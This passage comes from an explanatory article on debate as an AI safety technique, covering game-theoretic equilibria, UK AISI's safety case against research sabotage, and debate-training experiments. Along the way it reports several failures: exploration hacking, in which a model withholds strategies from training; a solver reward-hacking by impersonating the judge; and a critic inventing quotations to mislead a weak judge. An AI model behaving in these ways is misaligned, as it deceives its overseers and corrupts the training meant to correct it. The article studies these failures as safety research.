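This result shows that a large number of possible messages doesn't by itself make debate unlearnable. But it leaves the hardest task to the oracle, which has to find the best reply, and that may require finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The result also describes average play over all of training, so the final version of a debater may not be close to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players can each use the three gestures equally often over time and still keep changing strategy.

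Equilibria can be hard to compute even in small games if the players' interests are only partly opposed. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies several experts who commit in advance to what they will say in each state. It proves that finding one expert's best policy is NP-hard even when there is only one other expert. Each message from the other expert leaves the decision-maker with a different belief, so the first expert has to design a single policy for all of those beliefs.

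Finding an equilibrium can be *PPAD-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for finding Nash equilibria in arbitrary two-player games. No such algorithm is known. Finding an equilibrium can be this hard even with two experts, two states and four actions, if the experts have many possible messages.

The proof relies on states in which the decision-maker is indifferent between actions. If she always has a single best action and the experts have enough messages, a fully revealing equilibrium is easy to find.

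Experts who learn to increase their own payoffs could still easily settle on hiding something. Hossain and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the experts' payoffs in randomly generated games and used it to search for *local equilibria*, in which no expert gains by changing his policy slightly. The experts typically did better in these equilibria than under full revelation.

These hardness results apply to experts who commit and don't automatically carry over to cheap talk. When one expert reports on a single number with squared losses, a short formula gives all the intervals.

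### What a developer would still have to show

UK AISI's safety case sketch turns the question of equilibrium into a list of claims about a particular system. The system is an AI agent that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for about 12 hours, does work that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. To argue that the agent won't sabotage the research, the developer has to defend four claims:

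1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by any change of strategy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small share of questions.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. They also support part of the first by showing that debaters of a reasonable size could play the equilibrium, but they don't show that training will produce such debaters.

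Training can appear to have finished when no small change improves either debater, even though a very different strategy would do better. UK AISI is most worried about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use an effective objection because he doesn't want people to learn about it. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. One of its suggestions is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

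Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked, because their theorem keeps that reward below a known level if she is often wrong. But this limit holds only if Bob plays a good reply, so a high reward could also mean that Bob is weak or has stopped trying.

The second claim also needs more than a theorem. The developer has to show that human judges would reach the truth if they considered every possible argument and counterargument. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a debater might still change what a word means from one subclaim to the next, as in the argument about the iceberg. The arguments also have to be stable, and the sketch leaves a space for evidence of stability but doesn't fill it in.

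For the third claim, the developer keeps running debates on the agent's answers and actions, and retrains the agent regularly. With a perfect reward, the total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, would be at most proportional to *hk*√*T*, where *h* is the most harm one decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions between rounds of training. Making four times as many decisions would then only double this bound. The bound is of little use if a single decision could be catastrophic, which is why the agent works in an isolated datacentre.

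For the fourth claim, UK AISI cautiously assumes that every mistake is the most harmful one the agent could make. It also proposes debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every debate. It admits that a paper could pass while containing true but subtly misleading claims, which is the kind of freedom Holland and colleagues describe. UK AISI concludes that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

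### What language models have done so far

In the cheap-talk experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, language models mostly reported the state plus their bias instead of playing an equilibrium. They behaved almost the same whether they were told to maximize their own payoff or to be honest.

However, the models would not have gained from being vague in this experiment, because the decision-maker was a statistical procedure that learned from the messages how to correct for exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, a model that revealed everything lost 0.0144 on average, compared with about 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. When the prompt included the number of intervals, the models' own losses went up in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do if they could gain by hiding information, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they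 would test that next.

Debate has helped human judges, but by far less than the theorems guarantee. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 507 people judged questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help.

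The starting figure is below 50% partly because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. With two possible answers, 57.6% is only moderately better than guessing at random. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Among weaker AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The experiment did not test the theorems, because nobody had trained the debaters to win and the debates didn't narrow down to a claim that the judge could check.

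Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and the weaker Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout, as the judge. In the ordinary method, the judge rewards a single solver for answers the judge believes are correct. In the debate version, one copy of the model, Alice, proposes a solution, and a second copy, Bob, criticizes it before the judge decides.

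Without Bob, Alice soon learned *reward hacking*, which means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem. About 90% of her answers included text impersonating the judge or a critic by 30% of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the reward came from the known right answers. Her accuracy with Bob also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice than the higher peak because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

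To see whether the debaters were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. After about 40% of training, the win rates were fairly stable, and there was no clear sign that the debaters were cycling through the same strategies. This result is encouraging, but the test matched each debater only with similar versions of its opponent, so a very different strategy might still beat both.

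The experiment also shows how strongly the rewards shape behaviour. Some versions of Bob were told to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution, but after training both criticised Alice's work in the same way. When Alice was told to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

But honesty wasn't always the best way to win. Without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew very long and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting him to 150 words or fewer stopped this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. When the judge could hardly reason for itself, he invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues,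 also from 2026, in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious criticism.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to train Bob. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, but in this test Bob could learn to recognize a wrong answer and still struggle to convince a weak judge that it was wrong.
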